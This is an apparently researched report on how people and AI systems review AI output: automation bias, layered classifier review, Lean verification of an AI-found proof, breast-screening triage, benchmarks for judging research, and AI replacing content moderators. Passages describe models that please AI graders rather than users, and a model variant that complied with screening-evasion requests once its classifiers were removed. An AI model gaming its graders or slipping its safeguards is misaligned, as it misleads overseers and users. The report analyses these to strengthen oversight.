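If ρ is 1, the planted errors are a fair test. If it is 1.5, the reviewer in the example misses 60% of the AI's own errors instead of 40%, and 3% of outputs remain wrong instead of 2%. To estimate ρ, the employer would need experts to recheck outputs that the reviewer has already approved. Rechecking about 750 outputs would measure a remaining error rate of 2% to within one percentage point. That is expensive if each output takes an hour, but the employer only needs to do it occasionally to check whether the cheaper test with planted errors is reliable.

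### Judging before seeing the answer

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Ghanem cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance on AI. But Recchia's freelancers also recorded an estimate first, and it didn't protect them, perhaps because they knew no Lojban and their guesses were easy to abandon. A radiologist who has written down "probable tumour" has a reason to look again when the machine disagrees.

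Having experts reach their own conclusions before they see the AI's is promising but slow. A manager who did this for a report would lose much of the time the AI's draft was meant to save. The employer could require it only for a sample of cases, or only for the question that matters most, such as the diagnosis or the size of the loan.

Recchia and colleagues also tried giving people the chatbot's arguments for both answers before they began questioning it. This made people more accurate when the chatbot's own answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. It could still be worth using where accepting a wrong answer would be especially harmful.

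### Limiting the load

Reviewers need enough time, but limiting how many outputs they check doesn't always help them catch more errors. Suppose a hurried reviewer who reads everything catches 40% of errors, and a slower one who reads half the outputs catches 60% of the errors in that half. If the half is chosen at random, the slower reviewer catches only 30% of all errors, fewer than the hurried one. If triage puts 80% of the errors into that half, the slower reviewer catches 48%, and the limit is worthwhile. A limit also works if the company hires more reviewers or holds back outputs nobody has read.

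Ghanem argues that when the volume is high, carefully checking a sample of actions will catch more mistakes than asking people to approve every one, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Ghanem also assumes that the company has restricted the AI to actions that can be undone.

Breaks probably help people who monitor a system continuously. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, describes an early experiment in which people responded more slowly as a 40-to-50-minute watch went on, then improved after an interruption. Extra time alone seems to help less when people are searching for rare targets. In seven experiments summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried forcing searchers to slow down and having two people search together, but neither helped them find more.

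Only one of the seven approaches worked. Searchers had short bursts in which targets were common and they were told immediately whether they were right. Employers could do this by planting errors, which would test reviewers and train them at the same time. The searchers also raised more false alarms, so this approach suits security screening better than work where each false alarm delays a patient or a customer.

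### Practice without the machine

People who only check a machine's work gradually lose the skill they need to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed four decades ago that as automation becomes more reliable, people have to take over less often and are less practised when they do. Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers regularly do the task unaided and that employers measure how many planted errors reviewers catch without help.

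This recommendation rests more on Bainbridge's argument than on trials with people who review AI output, but following it adds little work. If a radiologist reads one scan in twenty without AI, and each of those scans takes twice as long, the total workload rises by 5%. The hospital also learns whether the radiologist can still find tumours alone. If the unaided results get worse from year to year, the hospital can add more practice before it needs someone to catch an AI mistake.

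## Can AI systems take over the reviewing?

AI systems can take over most of the reading. How far people can rely on them depends on whether anyone can find out when they were wrong. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof, and a tumour that a screening programme misses often causes symptoms within a couple of years, but there is no similar way to find out which of two research proposals was the better idea.

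### A layered arrangement

A company can arrange machine and human reviewers in layers, starting with the cheapest. Suppose an insurer's chatbot writes a million answers a day, and 10,000 of them contain a serious error.

1. A small classifier screens every answer. It flags 9,000 of the wrong answers and 49,500 of the sound ones.
2. A larger, slower model examines the 58,500 flagged answers alongside each customer's policy. It blocks 8,000, of which 7,500 are wrong. It clears 47,500, including 500 wrong ones, and refers the remaining 3,000 to people because it can't settle them.
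3. People decide those 3,000 hard cases, of which 1,000 are wrong.
4. People also read a random sample of the answers that the machines released.

If each hard case takes five minutes, 42 people could decide them all. Reading all million answers at 30 seconds each would take about 1,400 people. If people decide every hard case correctly, this arrangement stops 8,500 of the 10,000 errors. The other 1,500 reach customers because the classifier misses 1,000 and the larger model clears 500.

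In this example, people see about 5% of what the classifier flags. In practice, the share can be far smaller. At Anthropic, people read about one in 2,000 of the agent transcripts that monitors flag.

### Why people have to sample the rest

The insurer's records include the 8,500 errors it stopped but not the 1,500 it missed, so it can't calculate its catch rate from them. If the number of flags falls, the insurer also can't tell from that number alone whether the chatbot has improved or a new version is making a kind of mistake that the classifier doesn't recognise. Customers will report some of the errors, but many won't notice a plausible wrong answer about their cover.

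Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 answers drawn at random from the 989,000 that no person has seen, and finds 15 errors. That suggests about 1,500 missed errors a day across all 989,000. Allowing for chance, the true number is probably between 800 and 2,450, so the arrangement catches between 78% and 91% of errors. An auditor who read only answers that the classifier scored as slightly suspicious would find more errors per hour but would learn nothing about the ones it scored as safe.

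Sampling each layer separately also helps. Errors are about ten times as common among the answers the larger model cleared as among those the classifier never flagged, but fewer than 500 of the auditor's 10,000 answers would come from the cleared group. Reading another 2,000 cleared answers would find about 21 errors, enough to tell whether the larger model is too lenient. The insurer should also sample the blocked answers, or it may never discover that 500 of them were fine.

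Auditors also miss errors. One who recognises only 60% of errors would find nine instead of 15, and the insurer would think its machines were more accurate than they are. The insurer can correct for this by testing the auditor with planted errors.

One layer of safeguards can hide a weakness in another. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening when the surrounding biological classifiers were switched off. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused, so testing only the complete system would have missed the weakness. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

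### Where a program can check the answer

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. At ten seconds a line, a mathematician would need about 34 working years to read it. Volunteers certified the proof as correct within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

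*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, so it needs no insight into prime numbers. The log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), published on the day of the release, shows that on a large computer one checker accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes and another in 28 minutes.

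Mathematicians still had to confirm that the theorem Alpöge proved was the Riemann hypothesis, because a checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural-looking version in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept the proof.

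For the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems, people had only about twenty lines to read, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. The hypothesis itself is stated in a single line in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The line states that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at negative even numbers.

Even that line needed a correction. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one. An early draft failed to exclude that point, and the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed. The omission was harmless because the assigned value is about −0.98, but a value of zero would have made the statement false. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published the formal statement sixteen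 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

The volunteers used programs for the rest, but they had to decide which checks were necessary. They used two independent tools to compare the theorem in Alpöge's files with Mathlib's statement, and they confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. They also ran several checkers on an exported copy of the proof, which could not contain malicious code that interfered with the result. Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them, and Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through.

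Other theorems leave people with much more to read. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, and the meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its AI-generated theorems, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

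Checking a proof doesn't make anyone understand it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the machine checks and began writing an explanation for human readers with help from three AI systems. By 22 November the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians can be sure the theorem is true long before they know why, much as a software company can merge code that passes every test but none of its engineers can explain.

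Most AI output can't be checked this way, because nobody can write down exactly what a correct answer would be. An insurer can have a program verify that a letter quotes the right policy number and adds up the payments correctly, but it can't formally specify what makes the letter kind to someone whose husband has just died.

### Where the outcome becomes known later

Breast screening is a good test of triage because doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers that screening missed. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In 2021 and 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either that method or one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

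| | Two radiologists | AI triage |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False alarms | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Triage cut the number of readings by 44%. The last row, from results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, matters most for safety. It counts "interval cancers", which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Radiologists overlooked some of these tumours, and others grew later. There were 82 interval cancers with AI triage and 93 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether triage was appreciably worse, and it ruled out an increase of more than about 18%.

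The trial is strong evidence that AI can decide which mammograms need a second reader, but it doesn't show that AI can decide which need no reader, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram in both groups. It also tested only one AI system in one country's screening programme. Some of the additional cancers found may have grown too slowly to ever harm the women, so a higher detection rate is not purely a benefit.

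Companies that use AI triage in other fields could run similar trials, but they often see only some of the outcomes. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but it can learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid only by approving a few of them at random and accepting some losses. The Swedish researchers could compare missed cancers because they could count later cancers in women whom the radiologists had cleared.

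### Where experts disagree

AI reviewers are weakest where there is no answer to check against and no later outcome to wait for. *TASTE* (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton had a model write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals where the same researcher, strongly confident after discussion, scored one at least two points above the other.

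The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the researcher 77% of the time. Almost all the models scored close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best at general agent tasks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is too large to rank the models reliably, but the results suggest a real gap between the best model and the researchers.

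Experts were hardly a reliable standard themselves. Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when they had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident, and to 77% when the test also excluded pairs without a large difference in score. Each model, by contrast, judged alone. A single researcher reading a proposal quickly might do no better than Fable 5.

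Swapping the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Averaging over the two orders can reduce the first fault, and hiding the question can reduce the second, so the gap may well narrow.

Models do much better at research when they can measure the result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts fixed problems in AI research and measured how efficiently they designed experiments to solve them. The best model needed less than half the computing time to match the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. This doesn't conflict with the TASTE result, because TasteVal tests designing experiments rather than reviewing other people's ideas. Models in TasteVal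 can see that an experiment gave a poor result and try something else, while models in TASTE never find out whether they picked the wrong proposal.

### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

Two AI models can share far more misconceptions than two human reviewers who studied at the same school, because developers train the models on much of the same text. If both models have learned the same outdated tax rule, for example, the one reviewing is unlikely to catch the other's mistake. When a company uses the same model to write and to review, the writer and reviewer may share almost all their misconceptions.

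Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gets 10% wrong, and an automated reviewer answering the same questions also gets 10% wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of questions, and only 1.2% of the agreed answers are wrong. Now suppose the reviewer repeats 60% of the first model's mistakes. They agree more often, on 92% of questions, but 6.5% of the agreed answers are wrong. In general, the share of agreed answers that are wrong is

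er ÷ (1 − 2e + 2er)

where e is each model's error rate and r is the share of the first model's mistakes that the reviewer repeats. If r is 1, the two always agree and the agreed answers are wrong 10% of the time, exactly as often as without a reviewer. High agreement between two models can therefore be a bad sign, and a company can't tell which case it is in without checking some of the agreed answers by other means.

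Training can make the problem worse. A model trained against an AI judge may learn to produce whatever the judge rates highly, including answers that only look good. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pleasing AI graders in ways that may not match what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression of a model released ten days earlier, but one would expect this kind of training to have that effect.

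Using another company's model as the reviewer should help somewhat. Giving the reviewer information that the author didn't have, or making it run the code instead of reading it, probably helps more, because the verdict then depends less on what the two models have in common. The checks on the Riemann proof are an extreme example. Claude helped find the proof, and Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run their checks, but the verdicts came from separate checking programs that follow fixed rules. Mathematicians would have had little reason to believe the proof if Claude had merely read it and called it convincing.

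### What machine review costs

Automated review is so much cheaper than human review that its price rarely decides whether to use it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had GPT-4o and three graduate students grade image captions that 208 people had written in November 2024, 20 captions per person. The AI grading cost $11.67, or about 0.3 cents a caption, plus a day of a researcher's time to write and run the program. The students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total, or about $1.56 a caption.

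At the 0.3 cents GPT-4o cost per caption, checking 2.5 billion chatbot answers a day would cost about $2.6 billion a year. That is far below the $150 billion in wages estimated earlier for human readers, but still large, which is why a layered arrangement starts with a small classifier. If the classifier flags one answer in a thousand, and the stronger model spends ten times as much on each flagged answer as GPT-4o did on a caption, the second layer would cost about $26 million a year. These figures only give a sense of scale, because prices have changed since 2024 and chatbot answers differ from captions.

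The comparison also has to include mistakes. Replacing a quick 17-cent human check with a 0.3-cent machine check saves about $1,700 per 10,000 outputs, but that saving isn't worth it if the machine misses even one wrong dose that a person would have caught.

Automated review can also change the work people submit. Almog and colleagues told some participants that ChatGPT would judge their captions and others that a person would. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions in less time, and both human and AI graders rated those captions lower in quality for their length. This group was also almost twice as likely to use outside tools, though this did not explain the lower quality. People may behave differently in a job they hope to keep than in a 75-minute online task. Still, an employer who brings in an automated reviewer should check whether the work gets worse, as well as whether the reviewer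 grades it correctly.

### What is left for people

People have to decide what counts as an error and how many errors to tolerate. In the insurer's case, someone has to decide whether stopping 7,500 wrong answers is worth blocking 500 correct ones, and a more accurate model can't make that choice. The Swedish researchers made a similar decision when they set the score at which a mammogram would get a second reader. Once people write down such a standard, a machine can apply it a million times, so a careless sentence in the instructions does much more damage than one careless reviewer.

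People also have to settle disputes. The TASTE researchers agreed much more often after they had talked and felt sure of their judgement, which is a reason to have two people discuss hard cases instead of giving them to one. An hour's discussion is expensive, but a layered arrangement leaves far fewer cases that need it. When a dispute keeps coming up, the company can add the decision to the automated reviewer's instructions and stop paying people to repeat it.

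Auditing AI systems requires people who are good at the underlying work, and automation makes those people harder to train. Junior staff usually learn by handling easy cases, which are the first to be automated. The insurer could have trainees read part of the random sample, where most answers are ordinary, and have an experienced colleague check their decisions. This would add little work, because somebody has to read the sample anyway.

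Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result. A company can replace an automated reviewer that approves a dangerous answer, but the reviewer can't compensate the customer or explain its decision to a court. Naming a responsible person only helps if that person can see the audit results, change the thresholds and switch the system off. Otherwise, they are only there to take the blame for the 1,500 wrong answers a day that no person saw.

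## What happens to content moderation when AI replaces moderators?

Social media companies employed thousands of human reviewers long before chatbots appeared, and some are now replacing them with AI. The results are unusually easy to follow because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to report twice a year how many moderators they have for each official EU language, what they remove and how often they reverse a decision.

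### How many moderators are left

TikTok had a peak of 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, according to Euronews (2024). Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* lists 5,807 moderators and 159 million EU users by December 2024. In the first half of 2026, TikTok had 3,738 moderators and 189 million users there, according to Social Media Today. It had cut its moderators by 41% in two years, even though it added 64 in the latest period. It now has one moderator for every 51,000 users, compared with one for every 27,000 at the end of 2024.

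Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two reports in 2026, according to Social Media Today. These totals don't show how few moderators cover some languages. The table gives figures for the second half of 2025 from Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of eight platforms.

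| Language | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok | YouTube | Snapchat | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2,961 | 336 | 533 | 80 | 36 |
| Portuguese | 1,923 | 93 | 245 | 35 | 13 |
| German | 659 | 366 | 316 | 89 | 43 |
| Danish | 25 | 11 | 24 | 56 | 0 |
| Latvian | 2 | 5 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), more than 60% of the moderators Meta includes in its EU count work in Spanish or Portuguese, and those teams also cover users outside the EU. Even these large teams may be short-staffed, since *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that Spanish and Portuguese get far fewer moderators than English for the same amount of content.

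Small languages have fewer moderators per user. In the first half of 2025, Meta had one German-speaking moderator for every 58,000 Facebook users in Germany and Austria, and one Latvian-speaking moderator for every 370,000 in Latvia. The same moderators also covered Instagram.

Snapchat has increased its Danish-speaking moderators from 15 to 56 since 2023, while TikTok has cut its own from 27 to 11. These counts are rough, because platforms can count a moderator once for each language they speak and don't have to report how many hours anyone works.

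### Meta's plan and what its employees describe

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside moderation companies. It would deploy each system only after that system had consistently outperformed the existing methods. In early tests, the new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

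By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. The first to lose their jobs would be contractors whose employers' contracts Meta didn't renew. The newspaper's sources said Meta aimed to save billions of dollars and help pay for AI investments. Meta denied this and said it wanted better moderation.

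Meta also laid off about a tenth of its own workforce. According to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026), the company considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second round of layoffs because its AI agents had achieved less than it hoped. The plan's failure shows that Meta can overestimate how soon AI can do its employees' work, but it doesn't show that the moderation systems work badly, because the plan went well beyond moderation.

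In November 2026 several Meta employees described the results to the Guardian. One said that "skeleton teams" now ran moderation and that some teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the same employee had tried several times to raise a problem with a particular team, only to find that the whole team had gone. The employees also said the AI often removed harmless posts and had trouble with nuance, especially in languages other than English.

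These are a few anonymous people whose colleagues have lost their jobs, and they are more likely to hear about the AI's failures than its successes. They should know whether a team still exists, but they are less able to judge whether the AI makes more mistakes overall than the moderators did.

Outside evidence is also limited. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 takedowns of Meta accounts in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate of recorded takedowns rose sixfold, but some of the increase may be because more people learned where to report them.

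### What Meta's averages leave out

Meta told the Guardian that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta also rejected claims of political bias and said that users could appeal. Meta attributed the 13% and 10% figures to its "latest tests", but it had given the same figures in June. Around that time, it told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. A result for one model doesn't necessarily apply to the other, so Meta should say which one it tested.

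Even if both figures are right, moderation can get much worse for some posts while improving on average. Suppose moderators make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and the AI makes 87, or 13% fewer. If 100 of those decisions concern posts in small languages, the AI could still make far more mistakes than moderators on those posts.

| | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 posts in large languages | 90 | 67 |
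| 100 posts in small languages | 10 | 20 |
| All 1,000 posts | 100 | 87 |

The AI is better overall but makes twice as many mistakes in the small languages. Mistakes also differ in severity. If the AI wrongly removes fewer holiday photographs but leaves up more death threats, its average can improve while users become less safe.

Meta's results suggest that the AI's performance varies a lot between rules. It reduced mistakes about sexual solicitation by more than 60% but mistakes overall by only 13%. If the tests are comparable, it must do much less well on some other rules, and it may do worse than people on a few. In 2025 Meta had claimed only that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

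An AI that makes fewer mistakes than moderators who decide within seconds might still make more than moderators who have five minutes. A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors in total. If cheap automated review lets Meta check twice as many posts, the 87 mistakes in the example become 174.

### What appeals reveal

Users' appeals are another way to look for mistakes. The table uses Meta's figures for Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025, before most of the recent changes. The last column shows the number of posts Meta restored after a complaint, divided by the number of complaints.

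| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Restored after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| All removals | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

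Machines already made nearly all the decisions about spam and nudity, while people still made most of those about bullying and threats. "I'm going to kill you" may be a joke between friends or a real threat, and a moderator may have to read the whole exchange to tell. Language models would take over these harder decisions, and a good record on spam is little evidence that they are ready to make them.

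Appeals against removals for nudity succeeded much more often than appeals against removals for bullying. This could mean that machines made more mistakes than people, but a second reviewer may also find it easier to recognise a wrongly removed painting than to overrule a colleague's reading of an insult.

Meta reports that it later restored 4.1% of what its automated systems acted on across Facebook and Instagram, but this average is misleading. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate was higher in every one of the EU's 24 official languages, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. The overall figure is probably lower because it also covers other material, such as accounts.

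Small languages don't consistently have high rates, since Estonian's was only 6.4%. A low rate may mean that the software makes few mistakes or that few users appeal. Meta calls the measure approximate, because some errors are never reversed and some restored posts were not errors.

TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. Over the same period, it reversed about 1.2 million decisions a month in the EU, 46% of those that users appealed. Both figures can be true because most users never appeal. The reversals equal about 2.7% of the decisions TikTok made on its own initiative in the EU, close to the 2.4% of automated decisions it calls incorrect. TikTok may therefore be counting a decision as correct unless someone successfully challenges it, in which case its reported accuracy would rise if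 appealing became harder.

According to the European Commission, users across all platforms have appealed 165 million decisions since the DSA took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them. Reversal rates vary too much between platforms to be a simple measure of accuracy. In the second half of 2025, LinkedIn reversed 69% of the decisions users complained about and X reversed 6%, but X had not decided about 70% of its complaints.

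Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Such bodies sent Meta 491 decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025 and ruled against the company in 295 of them, but Meta reported carrying out the decision in only 32% of disputes. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned 70% of the platform decisions it reviewed that had left reported hate speech online, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. People who take a case that far probably have stronger cases than most, so 70% is much higher than the platforms' overall error rate. Still, these cases show that platforms wrongly leave up some posts, which complaints about removals can't show.

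### TikTok's cuts in London and Berlin

In July 2025, TikTok's moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to replace about 150 of them with AI and outside contractors. The next month, the company announced that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). TikTok said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using more technology.

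The London workers had been about to vote on union recognition. Some of those who lost their jobs have brought legal claims alleging unfair dismissal and union-busting, which TikTok denies. A ruling in their favour would establish that the company treated them unlawfully, but not whether software can do their work.

TikTok says automated systems already make 97% of its removals, but that figure understates moderators' work. It leaves out every post that a moderator examined and left up, and it counts the removal of an obvious spam clip the same as the removal of a video that took ten minutes to judge. In the EU, people were involved in about 6% of TikTok's 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, or about 34,000 a day. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people catch what the algorithms miss, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm.

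### The case for replacement

No workforce could read everything on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content there that quarter, and Meta removed less than 1% of them. Platforms have always needed machines to do most of the searching for content that breaks their rules, so the dispute is about who should make the decisions that moderators used to make.

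AI can make moderation decisions much faster than people can. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati cites research by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that harmful or illegal content stayed up for an average of 12 days on TikTok and 16.5 days on Facebook before the platform acted. An investment scam can do most of its damage within a day. AI can also detect combinations of actions that a moderator would miss. Meta gives the example of someone logging in to an account from a new location, changing the password and then editing the account. Each step looks innocent alone, but together they suggest that a thief has taken over the account.

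An automated system can apply a rule more consistently than thousands of moderators in different offices. If a platform discovers that the system is misapplying the rule, it can correct the system once and recheck every affected post.

Replacing moderators with AI would also spare people from watching the worst material, which has left some moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. Preventing that harm is a good reason to automate these reviews even if the machine is only about as accurate as a person. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the first tasks it wants to automate. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who observes that critics condemn Meta for traumatising moderators but also complain when it replaces them. Heer replies that Meta created this dilemma itself by building platforms too big to manage.

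Speakers of small languages could benefit most. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Without AI, a platform would realistically have one moderator for Maltese, and most platforms would have none.

### The case against

A company with one Maltese-speaking moderator has almost nobody who can check whether its AI moderates Maltese posts correctly. Mistakes are therefore most likely to go unnoticed in the languages where AI could help most. Meta could hire a few speakers of each language to audit random samples, which would cost much less than hiring a full team of moderators.

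An AI's mistake can also affect many more posts than one moderator's. If a moderator mistakes a protest slogan for a threat, they remove a few dozen posts while colleagues leave the same slogan up, and the contradictory decisions may alert someone to the problem. An AI that makes the same mistake can remove all 50,000 posts containing the slogan within minutes. If this happens the day before an election, restoring the posts a week later would not undo the damage.

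Fewer moderators will also produce fewer new examples for training AI models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* notes that Meta trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers. The models need new examples because slang and politics keep changing. Meta says its systems adapt rapidly to new code words, but someone who knows the slang still has to confirm that they have adapted correctly.

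Replacing moderators also makes it harder for users to find anyone who can explain or correct a decision. One Meta employee told the Guardian that even people who know someone at the company now struggle to reach a person who can help with a complicated case. Meta's support assistant usually replies within five seconds, but that doesn't help users whose problems it can't solve.

The evidence for replacing moderators with AI is strongest for spam, common scams and easily recognised graphic material. It is weakest for harassment, threats and political speech, where moderators need to know who is speaking to whom. Meta could make a stronger case for replacement by publishing its error rates for each rule and language, and counting serious mistakes separately.

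### AI-generated posts

AI also gives moderators more to review. TikTok (2025) reported that creators had labelled more than 8.7 million videos as AI-generated, up 36%, and that it had automatically labelled about 5.5 million, up 81%. It removed fewer than 25,000 AI-generated videos for breaking its rules, down 53%. Most AI videos were apparently harmless, but TikTok still had to check them to find the harmful ones. The fall in removals may mean that fewer videos broke the rules or that TikTok missed more of them.

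AI also weakens one of the cheapest moderation tools. Platforms store records of images and videos they have already banned and automatically remove identical or nearly identical copies. A person who once reposted the same abusive video 1,000 times can now generate 1,000 different ones that match no stored record. The platform then has to rely on a moderator or on a classifier that can recognise new material.

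Some of this material stays up even after users report it. According to Harrison Dupré, Futurism found that Meta had failed to remove AI-generated videos showing physical child abuse and the sexual abuse of girls and young women. Meta has also had to remove advertisements for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make people in photographs appear naked.

As the number of posts grows, a fixed number of moderators would have less time for each one, which strengthens the case for automated moderation. The growth also makes independent checks more important, because Meta now uses AI to estimate how much prohibited material remains on its platforms, and that AI may miss the same kinds of material as the AI that removes posts.

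### Which decisions people still make

Meta says experts will design and test its AI systems and make the most complex, high-impact decisions, such as those about appeals from people whose accounts it has disabled and reports to the police. But it promises only that people will "play a key role" in these decisions, which could mean reading every appeal or supervising software that reads them.

It is expensive but possible for people to review every complaint about a moderation decision, though they can't review every post. Facebook closed about 109 million EU accounts in the first half of 2025, 97% of them automatically, and received 3.8 million complaints about closures. If a person spent five minutes on each complaint, Meta would need about 460 full-time reviewers. In the second half of 2025, TikTok received 2.5 million complaints a month about EU moderation decisions of all kinds. At five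 minutes each, TikTok would need about 1,800 people to review them, half the number of EU moderators it had at the time.

The speed of some decisions suggests that people don't examine every appeal this carefully. Instagram took a median of 12 minutes to decide a complaint, including any waiting time. The transparency reports don't show whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, although EU law restricts fully automated handling of complaints.

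People also still handle most formal reports that a post is illegal. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest and Snapchat all reported using no automation to process these notices in the second half of 2025, while YouTube processed 57% of its notices automatically. Most of YouTube's notices concerned copyright, which software can often check by comparing two recordings. But formal notices are a small part of moderation. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 650,000 of them from EU users and removed 23.8 million posts on its own initiative. A company can therefore have people handle every legal notice and still automate almost all of its other moderation decisions.

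## What human review and auditing does the law demand?

Laws are more specific than Meta's promises about when a person must be involved in a decision. Some require a person to make the decision, others let people ask for human review afterwards, and the EU's AI Act mostly requires that someone be able to step in. But none of the main rules specifies how long a reviewer must spend on a case or how many errors they must catch.

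### The AI Act

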